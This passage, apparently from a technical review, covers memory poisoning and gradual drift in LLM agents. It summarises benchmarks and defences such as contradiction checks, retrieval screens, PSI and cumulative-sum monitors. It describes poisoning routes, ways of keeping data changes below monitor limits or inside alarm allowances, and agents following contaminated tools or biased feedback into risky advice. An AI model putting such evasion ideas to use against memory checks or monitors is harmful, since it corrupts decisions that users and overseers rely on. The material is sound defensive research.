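Here *a* measures how many words the entry shares with a trusted memory, *s* is 1 if a detail such as an email address or web domain differs, and *u* is 1 if the entry contains update language such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects entries that score above 0.58.

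Suppose Supplier A really changes its email address and announces the change as an update. If *a* is 0.6, the entry scores 0.82 and the check rejects it, as it would an attacker's version. The sentence "Supplier A misses its deadlines" has no address and no update language, so it can't score more than 0.45, and the check would store it even though it contradicts the delivery slips.

A language model could compare the meanings instead, but this would show only that two statements disagree, not which is true. If a false entry reached memory first and was marked as trusted, the check would reject the correction. The system should therefore quarantine a new entry that contradicts memory rather than reject it automatically.

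In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) propose checking each fact against its source before the agent stores it. A language model rates several times how well the source text supports the fact, and the system stores the fact only if the average score exceeds a threshold. With four models, this reduced the number of invented facts that reached memory, but it also rejected some true facts that the source only implied. The check does not stop the false claim on the rival's page, because the page fully supports it.

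### Entries that are harmful only later

A filter that runs before the write can't check an entry against what the agent will later retrieve alongside it or what the user will ask. *MemPoison* measures the effect of this limitation using 1,227 cases. In 353 of them, one entry is openly harmful. In 253, several plausible entries cause harm only in combination, and in 621, an entry becomes harmful only under a later condition.

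Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models and three types of memory. The table shows the percentage of responses that matched the attacker's goal.

| Defence | All cases | One openly harmful entry | Harmful in combination | Harmful under a later condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Contradiction check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model as judge | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
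| Novelty filter | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Lower ranking for less reliable sources | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Contradiction check, novelty filter and source ranking together | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The contradiction check removed about 89% of the corruption from openly harmful entries, but only 56% from combinations and 64% from later conditions. For openly harmful entries, it left a corruption rate of 4.8%, close to the 3.7% that remained when the system rejected every new entry, so stricter screening could have removed little more.

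In the earlier example of the closed port, a filter would check the note about Supplier A's shipping route and the note about the port separately, perhaps weeks apart, and neither contains anything it would reject. Ranking entries by source reliability works better here because the agents retrieved only three records at a time, so ranking one note lower can keep the two from being retrieved together. Ranking does little against an entry that is harmful on its own, since that entry needs only one of the three places.

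The defences seem to reduce accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly, since agents with all three combined answered 93.8% correctly, compared with 94.4% without a defence. But the ordinary test added no records beyond the initial harmless ones, which the contradiction check and the novelty filter let into memory unchecked. The test therefore doesn't measure how many genuine updates these two filters would reject.

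### Checking again at retrieval

When an agent retrieves a memory, the system has the user's current request and can use it to evaluate the entry. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen gives a language model the request and the retrieved memories. The model removes memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. It also removes instructions unless they came from a trusted source.

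Together, the strictest saving policy and the screen cut GhostWriter's average success rate to below 12% for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama. Undefended assistants followed the planted content about 60% of the time. The screen made up for much of Llama's poor performance with the checklist. But Torres and colleagues chose the policy's weights by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it. The screen also appears to check memories one at a time, so it could miss memories that are harmful only in combination.

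Torres and colleagues measured usefulness by giving the assistants questions and tasks about a simulated working week, including deadlines and meetings that had changed. On the memory system they report in most detail, the strictest policy and the screen each lowered the score for matching a reference answer by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, except with Llama. With Llama, the saving policies blocked many legitimate memories and lowered scores by more than that.

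A defence can remove more evidence than a small drop in accuracy suggests. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. One, a retrieval filter that asked a model whether to trust each memory, dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged and withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to drop only two.

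Accuracy didn't measurably change, with an estimated gain of 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). Of the 50 audited decisions, 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one, because the agent could usually answer from its other memories. A buying agent with only one record of a supplier's safety recall would have no other memory of the recall to use if that record were removed.

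Bhowmik also tested a model that screened whole messages before anything was stored, and it blocked only 0.4% of them. The retrieval filter probably made more mistakes because it saw a short extract without the original message or the user's question, and it could repeat the same mistake each time the memory came up. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter both the message and the question, but has not tested this. Meanwhile, a company should log every memory its filter withholds and have someone check a sample.

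### What screening can do for the other routes

A filter attached to the research agent's tools doesn't run when an attacker uses stolen credentials to write directly to the shared store. To catch these writes, the filter has to run at the store and check every agent's entries. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system in which each entry is signed with the key of the user, agent or upstream agent responsible for it. A filter in that system could apply different rules to each writer, such as rejecting bank details or instructions to skip a payment check when they come from the research agent.

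The plain note about Supplier A would still pass the filter. The filter may also have less evidence than it would for a web page, because a direct write can happen without a tool response to compare the note with. When Gao and colleagues used no defence, entries from other agents corrupted 63.9% of responses, almost the same share as tool responses did (63.8%).

Screening helps even less with gradual drift, because a filter that only rejects entries can't add the punctual deliveries that the records agent never stored. A check like ConsistencyGate could still stop a summariser from adding claims that no source supports, which is one way repeated rewriting distorts a memory.

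Filters can also cause drift. A contradiction check may reject the first genuine reports that a punctual supplier has started delivering late. A novelty filter may reject true notes about new suppliers because their names and addresses are unfamiliar, which would bias the buying agent's memory towards the suppliers it already uses. Counting rejected entries by supplier and type of event would help the company notice this drift.

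## How skewed data shifts memory gradually

As the delivery records showed, gradual drift can happen without an attacker or a false entry. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper, uses "semantic drift" for facts that change through repeated summarising and "procedural drift" for poor working methods that an agent reinforces. Both terms describe what ends up wrong, but to prevent drift, a company also needs to know where the distortion enters. There are four possibilities.

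| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative input | The data that reaches the agent differs from the world, and the agent stores it faithfully | The tracking feed covers only a mountain route where lorries often run late |
| Selective retention | The agent sees a fair sample but keeps some kinds of event more often than others | The records agent stores late deliveries and skips most punctual ones |
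| Repeated lossy rewriting | Each new summary replaces the last and loses or changes something | "Late twice during the March strike" becomes "often late" |
| Feedback | A stored belief changes what the agent does, and so what it observes next | The buying agent orders less from Supplier A and sees fewer of its deliveries |

Fixing one of these may not fix another. For example, a better retention policy can't provide records of deliveries that the tracking feed never covered.

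### How 10% late becomes 30.8%

Suppose Supplier A makes 200 deliveries and 20 of them are late, a true late rate of 10%. The records agent stores all 20 late deliveries but only a quarter of the 180 punctual ones, which is 45. The memory now holds 65 records, all of them true, and the share that are late is

20 / (20 + 45) ≈ 30.8%

More generally, let *p* be the true late rate and *k* the chance that the agent stores a punctual delivery, divided by the chance that it stores a late one. Then

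rate in memory = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

In the example, *p* is 0.10 and *k* is 0.25. The number of deliveries does not appear in the formula, so more data doesn't correct the error. After 20,000 deliveries the memory would still show about 30.8%, and the larger sample would make the wrong figure look more reliable. Losing records doesn't skew the rate if every delivery is equally likely to be lost. An agent that dropped three-quarters of all deliveries at random would have a *k* of 1, and its memory would show roughly the true 10%.

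Unrepresentative input has the same effect, and the two biases multiply. If the carrier reports every delay but only half of the punctual arrivals, and the records agent then keeps a quarter of the punctual arrivals it receives, *k* falls to 0.125 and delays make up 47% of the arrivals in memory.

The skew preserves the ranking of suppliers whose deliveries go through the same process. A supplier that is late 20% of the time would appear to be late 50% of the time, which is still worse than Supplier A. The skew causes harm when the buying agent applies a fixed limit on lateness or compares suppliers whose records differ in completeness. If another warehouse logs every delivery from Supplier B, the memory shows B's true rate of 20%, and B looks better than Supplier A although it is late twice as often.

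The easiest way to prevent this is to keep a running count of all deliveries alongside the notes. The numbers 200 and 20 take up less room than 65 notes and give the right rate. Without a count, a company can still correct the rate if it knows *k*, since 45 divided by 0.25 is 180. But when a model decides what is notable, nobody knows *k*, and it may change from week to week.

### What repeated rewriting loses

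Some agents write each summary partly from the previous one. OpenClaw's compaction prompt, which Min and Chen reproduce, includes the previous summary, the new conversation and an instruction to remove stale, duplicate and superseded details. That instruction could cause selective retention, because the model might remove 180 punctual deliveries as duplicates but keep 20 late ones that each had a different cause.

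In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) separated the harm done by summarising once from the harm done by summarising repeatedly. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Agents that were not told the rules failed, while agents that read a 300-character statement of them nearly always succeeded, so a short note could hold all the information needed. In the main test, eight agents played one round each. Each read the previous agent's note, played, and wrote a new note of at most 300 characters.

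On the ten games where the model gpt-6.1-sol lost most, these chains averaged 1.65 points out of 5 in the later rounds. The average rose to 3.47 when the writer could also read the full record of earlier rounds, with notes of the same length. Agents that received the full record and no note scored 4.29, about the same as a single agent that played all eight rounds (4.24). Summarising from summaries therefore caused about 70% of the loss, compared with 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. Liu chose these games because the losses were large. Across all 56 games, giving the writer the full record recovered about 61% of gpt-6.1-sol's loss.

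The notes left out many rules but seldom stated false ones. In the later rounds, gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated about half of the rules correctly and 6% wrongly. The agents had never worked out most of the missing rules. If one note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The next note repeated a false rule 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Asking the writer to keep a ledger of confirmed and open points didn't help. Longer notes did help, and the chain scored 3.83 at 1,500 characters.

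Rewriting can also make an agent worse than it would be with no memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it distil them into lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the body that is roughly the success rate.)

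Testing only puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the fall, since some of those successes may have been lucky. In a larger, more informative test on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in ten attempts, its average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could see and do when it updated its lessons.

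| How the model updated its memory | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons but did not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6 |

They call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but their figures suggest at least as strongly that a mistaken lesson does much of its harm by influencing the next one. Stopping the edits gained 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. For example, if a summary already describes Supplier A as unreliable, the model may read an ambiguous delivery slip as more evidence of that.

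The faulty lessons had three main problems. The model merged cases that did not belong together, and it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Also, when it saw only one narrow family of puzzles, it wrote lessons that worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. This third problem came from unrepresentative input, and rewriting made it worse.

More capable agents also declined. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memory over 400 steps. Each improved at first, then fell 10 to 22 points from its peak. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below their no-memory scores, but Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above its no-memory score, so a rewritten memory can still help even as it gets worse.

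In another experiment, most of the loss came from the first summary. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, asked a small model 1,146 questions about ten long software conversations. It answered 90.1% correctly with the full conversation in view, 43.2% after one round of summarization and 36.8% after three. Each round also added about 60,000 tokens of new conversation, which may have distracted the model and caused some of the decline. The result probably differs from Liu's because Dennis and colleagues tested facts that someone had stated outright, which a summary either keeps or drops, whereas Liu's agents had to work out rules from several rounds of evidence.

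The losses were uneven, which turns forgetting into drift. After three compactions, the model correctly answered 62.0% of questions about the user's general preferences but 31.5% of those about specific project events. Preferences are easier to guess, but after correcting for guessing, the summaries still kept about half of the preferences and less than a third of the events. A general statement about Supplier A could likewise outlast the record of the strike that explains it.

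The agent may show no sign that anything is missing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports experiments in which compaction destroyed 60% of facts and 54% of project constraints, and the model used reasonable defaults instead without any error message.

Summarising can still help an agent whose memory is limited. When *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent with a limited text memory, final recall was 76% with rewriting and 14% without it, because without rewriting the size limit removed most of what the agent had seen. It is safer to keep the raw records outside the context window and write each new summary from them, as Liu recommends. The sources saved for provenance can also serve as these records, but they can't restore punctual deliveries that the records agent never saved.

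### When a belief decides what the agent sees next

Suppose the company avoids suppliers that are late more than 20% of the time. The buying agent finds 30.8% in memory and cuts its orders from Supplier A from 20 a month to 2. The records agent then starts storing every delivery, and Supplier A is still late 10% of the time. The memory needs 70 more deliveries, 7 of them late, before the rate falls to 20%:

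(20 + 7) / (65 + 70) = 20%

This would take three and a half months at 20 deliveries a month, but almost three years at 2 a month. If the buying agent stopped ordering altogether, the rate would never change. The retention policy caused the original skew, but the agent's caution about ordering keeps it in place after someone has fixed the policy.

Feedback can also create an error when the records are complete. If the buying agent drops any new supplier whose first delivery is late, it will lose one in ten suppliers as good as Supplier A, and each will stay in memory as 100% late. A bad supplier whose first delivery happens to arrive on time gets more orders, and the agent soon sees that it is often late, so mistakes against a supplier last longer than mistakes in its favour.

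*Belief Memory* (2026) gives a similar example from software. An agent that stores "API X failed" becomes less likely to call that API again, so it misses evidence that the API now works. The paper attributes this to storing a single conclusion without its uncertainty, and proposes a memory that returns a range of possible conclusions. A few trial orders would give the buying agent the missing evidence, though one might occasionally arrive late.

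An agent can also create a feedback loop by scoring its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which the agent scores its past episodes, and the scores influence which episodes it reuses. If the agent overrates a method, it uses that method more often, and each use produces another episode that it can overrate.

### MemEvoBench and biased feedback

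People can drive the same loop by praising wrong answers. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this in two settings. The first has 108 cases in which users ask for advice, covering 36 types of risk in seven domains: healthcare, mental health, finance, food safety, privacy, transport and customer service. The second has 83 cases in which agents use tools in simulated environments such as email and online shopping.

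Each case begins with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. Many of the misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or stretch a conclusion too far. The agent then answers three related questions, and the software adds the agent's response to the memory after each one. In the version with biased feedback, a model plays a user who criticises safe but inconvenient responses and praises risky shortcuts, and the software stores this feedback too. Another model, GPT-5.2, judges whether each response shows the intended risk.

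The table gives the percentage of misled responses, averaged over nine models. These averages are calculated from the published results for each model, because three of the six averages in the paper's text don't match those results.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 75.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
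| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 74.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

In the advice cases, storing the agent's own responses did not change the rate overall. The rate rose only when a user rewarded bad advice, and by the third round this biased feedback had added about 10 percentage points. The effect was larger for some of the models that did better without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 80%, and GPT-5 from 59% to 78%.

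Most of the rise in the tool tasks probably comes from the later questions being harder, not from drift. Xie and colleagues ran two of the models on these tasks without any memory, and the models' rates rose just as much, from 78.3% to 89.2% for Qwen3-32B. A fairer comparison is between the same round with and without feedback, which gives an effect of about 6 points in the third round.

Memory mattered much more in the advice cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave misled answers to 67.0% of the first questions with memory and 27.3% without it. But that difference comes from entries that were misleading from the start, so MemEvoBench mainly measures how biased feedback worsens an already corrupt memory. Three rounds are also too few to show what happens over months.

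One pattern in the answers, which Xie and colleagues call "success-only recall," resembles the delivery records, where storing only late deliveries makes a sound supplier look bad. A memory holds the gains from risky investments and none of the losses, so the investments look safer than they are and the agent gives overly optimistic advice.

Giving the agent web search and a tool for correcting its memory helped in the advice cases. With biased feedback, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's third-round rate from 80% to 30%. Safety instructions alone cut it only to 66%.

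### Harm from current data and harm from memory

Harm that appears over a long series of interactions does not necessarily come from memory. In *AgentDrift*, a study of financial advice, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) separated harm that came from memory from harm that did not. They replayed 23-step conversations with ten investors, using seven models. At every step, the agent looked up ten stocks, read news headlines and recommended a short list.

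Each conversation ran once with accurate tools and once with contaminated ones. The contamination reversed the risk scores, so a stock with the highest risk score, 5, appeared to have a score of 1. It also altered volatility and return figures, slanted the headlines and added a high-risk fund labelled as safe. Wu and colleagues describe this as a deliberately extreme stress test.

With contaminated tools, 65% to 93% of turns included at least one product too risky for the investor, depending on the model. In clean sessions the rate was already 46% to 78%, partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from and a single unsuitable one counted as a failure. The usual quality score, NDCG, measures how closely a ranking matches one by experts. It barely reflected the change, averaging between 99% and 125% of its clean value with contaminated tools. The experts' grades were the same for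 every investor, so replacing a safe stock with a risky one of similar grade did not lower the score. When Wu and colleagues gave unsuitable products no credit, the score fell to between 51% and 74% of its clean value.

To find the source of the harm, they compared the two lists at each step with a distance *D*, which is 0 for identical lists and grows as the products or their order differ. They then split the total:

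*D* from current data = distance when the tools are contaminated but the memory is clean

*D* from memory = total *D* − *D* from current data

They also looked at steps where the two sessions had identical memories. Any difference in recommendations at those steps could not be due to stored memory.

In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the harm came from the current data. Unsuitable products appeared in 94.8% of turns when the data was contaminated and the memory was clean, slightly more than the 92.6% when both were contaminated. The total distance was 0.384 with both contaminated and 0.314 with only the current data contaminated. Subtracting leaves 0.070, or 18%, for memory. But a corrupted memory with clean data gave 0.186, or 49%. These estimates of memory's share differ because the effects of data and memory overlap, so neither is exact.

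Even the difference of 0.186 may be mostly chance. When Wu and colleagues repeated clean sessions with the models they ran through online services, including Claude, the lists from two clean runs differed by 0.174 to 0.230.

The design also made it hard for a false belief to form. The memory had four fields: the investor's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and up to five recently recommended products. The agent couldn't store "this stock is safe" as it could in a free-text note. The first unsuitable recommendation came at the first step in 69 of the 70 conversations, so the harm wasn't gradual. The study is good evidence that agents follow bad data while their quality scores stay high, but it provides little evidence about how a richer memory would change over months.

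Defenders have a reason to check incoming data as well as the memory store. Across 1,563 contaminated turns, no agent explicitly questioned whether its tools were reliable.

### True preferences in the wrong place

An accurate memory can also distort an unrelated decision. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built the MEMDRIFT benchmark to measure this. In one case, the memory records that the user likes to skim novels. When the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent picks "quick" validation over "comprehensive". Similarly, a note that the purchasing manager takes the cheapest flights on holiday might lead the buying agent to order the cheapest grade of safety inspection.

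MEMDRIFT has 105 such scenarios in seven professional domains. The biased memories reflect five personal tendencies, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. Dabas and colleagues ran each scenario with no memory, with neutral memories and with biased memories. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that move from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

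These rates describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The memories also sometimes shared words with the tool's settings. When they swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

This fault is related to gradual drift, but the agent's belief is true. The user really does skim novels, and the agent goes wrong only when it applies that preference to a catalogue, just as the buying agent wrongly applied a correct note about refrigerated goods to steel. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes the same error when an agent applies one user's valid preference to someone else or to a shared decision.

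However, the misuse can become real corruption when the preference is stored. Dabas and colleagues repeated the test with three memory frameworks that automatically select what to keep from a conversation. The frameworks often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. "Likes to skim novels" is true, but storing it as "prefers quick checks" misrepresents what the user wants at work. A company can reduce both the misuse and the corruption by storing the setting in which the user stated a preference and passing on only the preferences that fit the task.

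### Accident or attack

Lam and colleagues separate drift that arises inside a memory system from threats that come from outside. The distinction is sound, but it may not be possible to tell from a store's contents which one occurred. Suppose a rival influences the carrier's tracking feed so that the feed passes on all 20 of Supplier A's late deliveries but only 45 of the 180 punctual ones, and the records agent stores everything it receives. The memory then holds the same 65 true records as it did when the records agent was careless and nobody attacked.

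A rival who invents deliveries is easier to catch than one who withholds them. With all 200 genuine deliveries in memory, the rival would have to add 60 false late ones to raise the late rate to 30.8% (80 of 260), and each false record would fail a check against the delivery slips. Withholding 135 punctual deliveries produces the same rate, but every remaining record would pass, so a filter that checks entries one at a time would reject none of them.

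Small changes to the data can be effective too. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, no risk score moved by more than one point, which kept the changes below the limit of their consistency monitors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended an unsuitable product in 93.9% of turns. The monitors also missed slanted headlines with accurate numbers, but these shifted the recommendations by only 0.176. Two clean runs can differ by about that much, so this result is weak evidence that the attack worked.

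The company can tell the two causes apart by comparing what each source sent with a full list of deliveries that neither the source nor the agent controls. If the punctual deliveries reached the records agent and it dropped them, the retention policy is at fault. If they never arrived, the fault lies with the source, which may be hostile or may have a gap in its coverage. An accidental gap should follow some practical boundary, such as a route or a warehouse, and affect every supplier that uses it. A gap that affects only Supplier A, or that moves when the company changes its policy, is more suspicious. A statistical alarm can show that the rate has shifted, but it can't identify the cause.

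Sometimes both causes are present. A rival that knows the records agent keeps notable events can skew the agent's memory without hiding or inventing anything. It can send the company a genuine report of every late delivery by Supplier A, and the agent will keep each one because of its own policy.

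## Detecting gradual drift

Every delivery note about Supplier A is true, so checking the notes one at a time won't reveal that together they show a late rate of 30.8% instead of 10%. A defender has to compare the whole set with something outside the memory.

### Why checks on single entries and steps miss drift

Removing a suspicious entry and checking what changes doesn't help much either. If the company removed one of the 20 late deliveries, the memory would contain 19 late deliveries out of 64, or 29.7%, and the buying agent would make the same decision. Some tools with "drift" in their name work this way. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory drift" for a single retrieved memory that diverts an agent's action, which is a different problem from a skewed collection of true records. Its detector estimates which memory is responsible.

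Checks on single steps have a similar weakness. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary followed 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the researcher describes four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks in particular could pass evaluations that judged each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more worrying at some stages than at others before they took full effect, so a team that tested at a less worrying stage could have judged a corrupted agent safe. The article gives no detection rates for the four types, so readers can't tell how much harder slow drift was to catch than the others.

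A backdoor attack leaves a planted entry that a defender can find. Drift does not, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which concludes that drift can be detected only by monitoring distributions across hundreds of sessions. That seems too pessimistic where the company has its own delivery count, because a single comparison with 200 delivery slips would show the gap between 10% and 30.8%.

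### Choosing the beliefs and the reference

The company can't monitor everything in memory, so it should start with beliefs that could change a costly decision and that somebody can check. For the buying agent, these include each supplier's late rate, its usual prices and its place on the approved list.

Each of these beliefs needs a trusted reference that no agent can edit. For the late rate, this could be the count of delivery slips in the warehouse's own system, using the same definition of "late" as the records agent. If the research agent's credentials could change that count, an attacker could change both figures together and the comparison would show no gap.

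An earlier copy of the memory is a poor reference. The records agent has skipped most punctual deliveries since its first day, so its memory has shown roughly 30.8% all along, and comparing it with last month's copy would not reveal the error.

The company should compare memory with the reference regularly, for example every week and after every compaction. It should measure the share of late deliveries in the store, in the entries that retrieval returns and in the agent's answers, because these can differ. Even if the store is balanced, a search for "problems with Supplier A" can mislead the buying agent by returning only the late deliveries. To measure the answers, the company can ask the same questions each time to a copy of the agent without write access, so that the test doesn't add entries to memory.

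Repeated testing matters because an agent's behaviour can change as its memory fills. *Remembering More, Risking More* tested office-assistant agents with eight memory designs in three scenarios, separating the effect of accumulated memory from that of changes in the incoming tasks. The same agent's safety results on the same data changed substantially as its memory grew.

When a comparison raises an alarm, someone should investigate before correcting the memory. The memory may have drifted, but Supplier A may also have got worse, or the warehouse may have changed its definition of "late". Correcting the memory automatically would also let anyone who tampered with the reference change the memory. During the investigation, a person can approve the orders that depend on the disputed rate.

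Alarms triggered by an agent's behaviour need particular care. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work by Leong on behavioural detectors that performed well in offline tests but almost always raised false alarms on harmless use that followed a similar course.

### The population stability index

The population stability index, or PSI, measures how far two distributions differ. The company sorts the records into categories, such as "late" and "punctual", and adds one term for each category:

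PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the category's share in the memory, *q* is its share in the reference, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 when all the shares match and grows as they move apart. For Supplier A it is

(0.308 − 0.10) ln(0.308/0.10) + (0.692 − 0.90) ln(0.692/0.90) ≈ 0.29

A PSI below 0.1 is conventionally considered stable, and one above 0.25 a major shift. These limits come from credit scoring, where lenders use the index to check whether new applicants still resemble the people whose records were used to build a scoring model. The limits are rules of thumb, not statistical tests, and they ignore the number of records. With five equally common categories and two samples of 30 records each, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.27, so an alarm set at 0.25 would go off in more than 40% of comparisons even if nothing had changed. With thousands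 of records, even a much smaller PSI would be far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The usual limits also don't reflect how the company uses the belief. Suppose, as before, that it avoids suppliers that are late more than 20% of the time. If Supplier A's remembered rate rises from 10% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08, which still counts as stable even though the supplier could be about to lose its orders.

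The company can set a better limit from its own data. It can draw many pairs of random samples from the reference and calculate the PSI for each pair to see how high the PSI gets by chance. It can then work out the PSI at which a decision would change, and set the alarm between these two values. If the PSI of the random pairs often exceeds the second value, the samples are too small.

The PSI formula fails if a category is empty in either sample. With a true late rate of 10%, a sample of 20 deliveries has a 12% chance of including no late ones. The choice of categories can also hide drift. If Supplier A is one of 50 suppliers of equal size and only its records drift, the overall late share might rise from 10% to about 10.4%, giving a PSI of about 0.0002, so each important supplier needs its own comparison.

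### Cumulative sums for small, persistent shifts

The index can fail to detect slow drift if the company compares each week only with the week before. Suppose a large supplier makes 100 deliveries a week and its true late rate stays at 10%. A fault in the tracking feed marks a growing number of on-time deliveries as late, so the late share of new records rises by one percentage point a week. The first comparison, 10% against 11%, gives a PSI of about 0.001. Later comparisons give even smaller values, so the index never triggers an alarm.

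A cumulative-sum test, a standard tool in industrial quality control, adds up small excesses until they become conspicuous. If *x*ₜ is the number of late records in week *t*, the test calculates

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 10 − 1.5)

The 10 is the expected number of late records, taken from the reference. The 1.5 allows for ordinary variation. It is commonly set to half the increase that the company wants to catch, which here is three late records a week. A week with few late records lowers the sum, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the sum passes 15, five times the normal week-to-week variation (a standard deviation of 3).

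| Week | Late share of new records | PSI against the previous week | PSI against the reference | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.0009 | 0.015 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 17% | 0.0007 | 0.043 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.0006 | 0.081 | 40.5 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.0005 | 0.270 | 180.5 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm in week 7, before the weekly share reaches the buying agent's 20% limit. The PSI measured against the fixed reference does not pass 0.25 until week 20. The table leaves out random variation, so a real alarm could come somewhat earlier or later.

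If the weekly counts were independent and normally distributed, these settings would produce a false alarm about once in 900 weeks. A company that ran the test on 50 suppliers would then get one about every four months, which a person can reasonably investigate. The company would also need a second sum to catch a falling late share, since a rival might want to make its own record look better.

An attacker who knows the settings can try to stay within the allowance. One extra late record a week would usually escape detection, but the late share would then settle at 11%. The allowance therefore limits the damage a patient attacker can do unnoticed, provided the expected value still comes from the reference. If the company resets the expected value every month to match the memory, the attacker can move it a little further each time.

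### SSGM and embedding distance

Many beliefs are sentences, which have no obvious categories to count. For these, Lam and colleagues propose comparing meanings as part of their Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, as in a vector database. The framework measures drift after *T* updates as

*δ* = 1 − sim(*E*(*M*ₜ), *E*(*K*))

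where *t* = *T*, *E* is the embedding model, *M*ₜ is the current memory and *K* is the true picture. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so *δ* is 0 when they point in the same direction. Since nobody has the true picture, Lam and colleagues suggest using a ledger of raw observations to which the system can add but which it can't edit.

The measure can miss the changes that matter most. "Supplier A is late 10% of the time" and "Supplier A is late 30% of the time" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be very close. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing the distance, and a harmless change of style may change it more. In Lam and colleagues' example of drift, several rewrites turn a memory that a user likes mildly spicy food into one that the user loves very spicy food. Even this might produce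 only a small *δ*, because both versions are about a taste for spicy food.

One changed belief among hundreds would have little effect on a single embedding of a large memory. It is safer to extract each important claim and compare its number, date, subject and negation directly with the reference. Embedding distance can still help find summaries that have drifted from their original subject.

The ledger also holds only what reached the agent, so a memory can match it perfectly and still be wrong.

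SSGM combines the measure with three controls:

- **A check before writing.** The system rejects an update that logically contradicts a protected set of core facts.
- **A check before reading.** The system withholds entries that the reader has no right to see or that have become too old.
- **Reconciliation.** At intervals, the system replays the ledger and corrects the working memory against it.

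Lam and colleagues argue that reconciliation limits drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most 0.01, a hundred rewrites could produce a total error of 1.0. Reconciling after every ten rewrites would limit the error to 0.1, plus whatever the correction leaves behind. But the proof assumes that reconciliation works, and that each rewrite adds a limited error however distorted the memory already is. Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which a model wrote better lessons when it couldn't see its old ones, cast doubt on the second assumption.

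Nobody has yet tested SSGM as a whole. Lam and colleagues report no experiments and leave three hypotheses for others to test, including that drift will level off in governed agents and keep growing in ordinary ones. There is evidence for some of SSGM's parts. Liu's agents did better when they wrote each note from the full record, which supports replaying the ledger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tests a defence that includes giving older memories less weight, but it tests this against deliberate poisoning rather than slow drift.

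Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a strict check before writing to memory may reject genuine changes, such as a user's new address. They leave open how a system should tell an update from drift.

### When the world has changed

Suppose the remembered late rate rises from 10% to 30% because Supplier A has lost half its drivers. Both the PSI and the cumulative sum raise an alarm, even though the memory is right and last year's reference is out of date. Changing the memory to match the reference would make it false.

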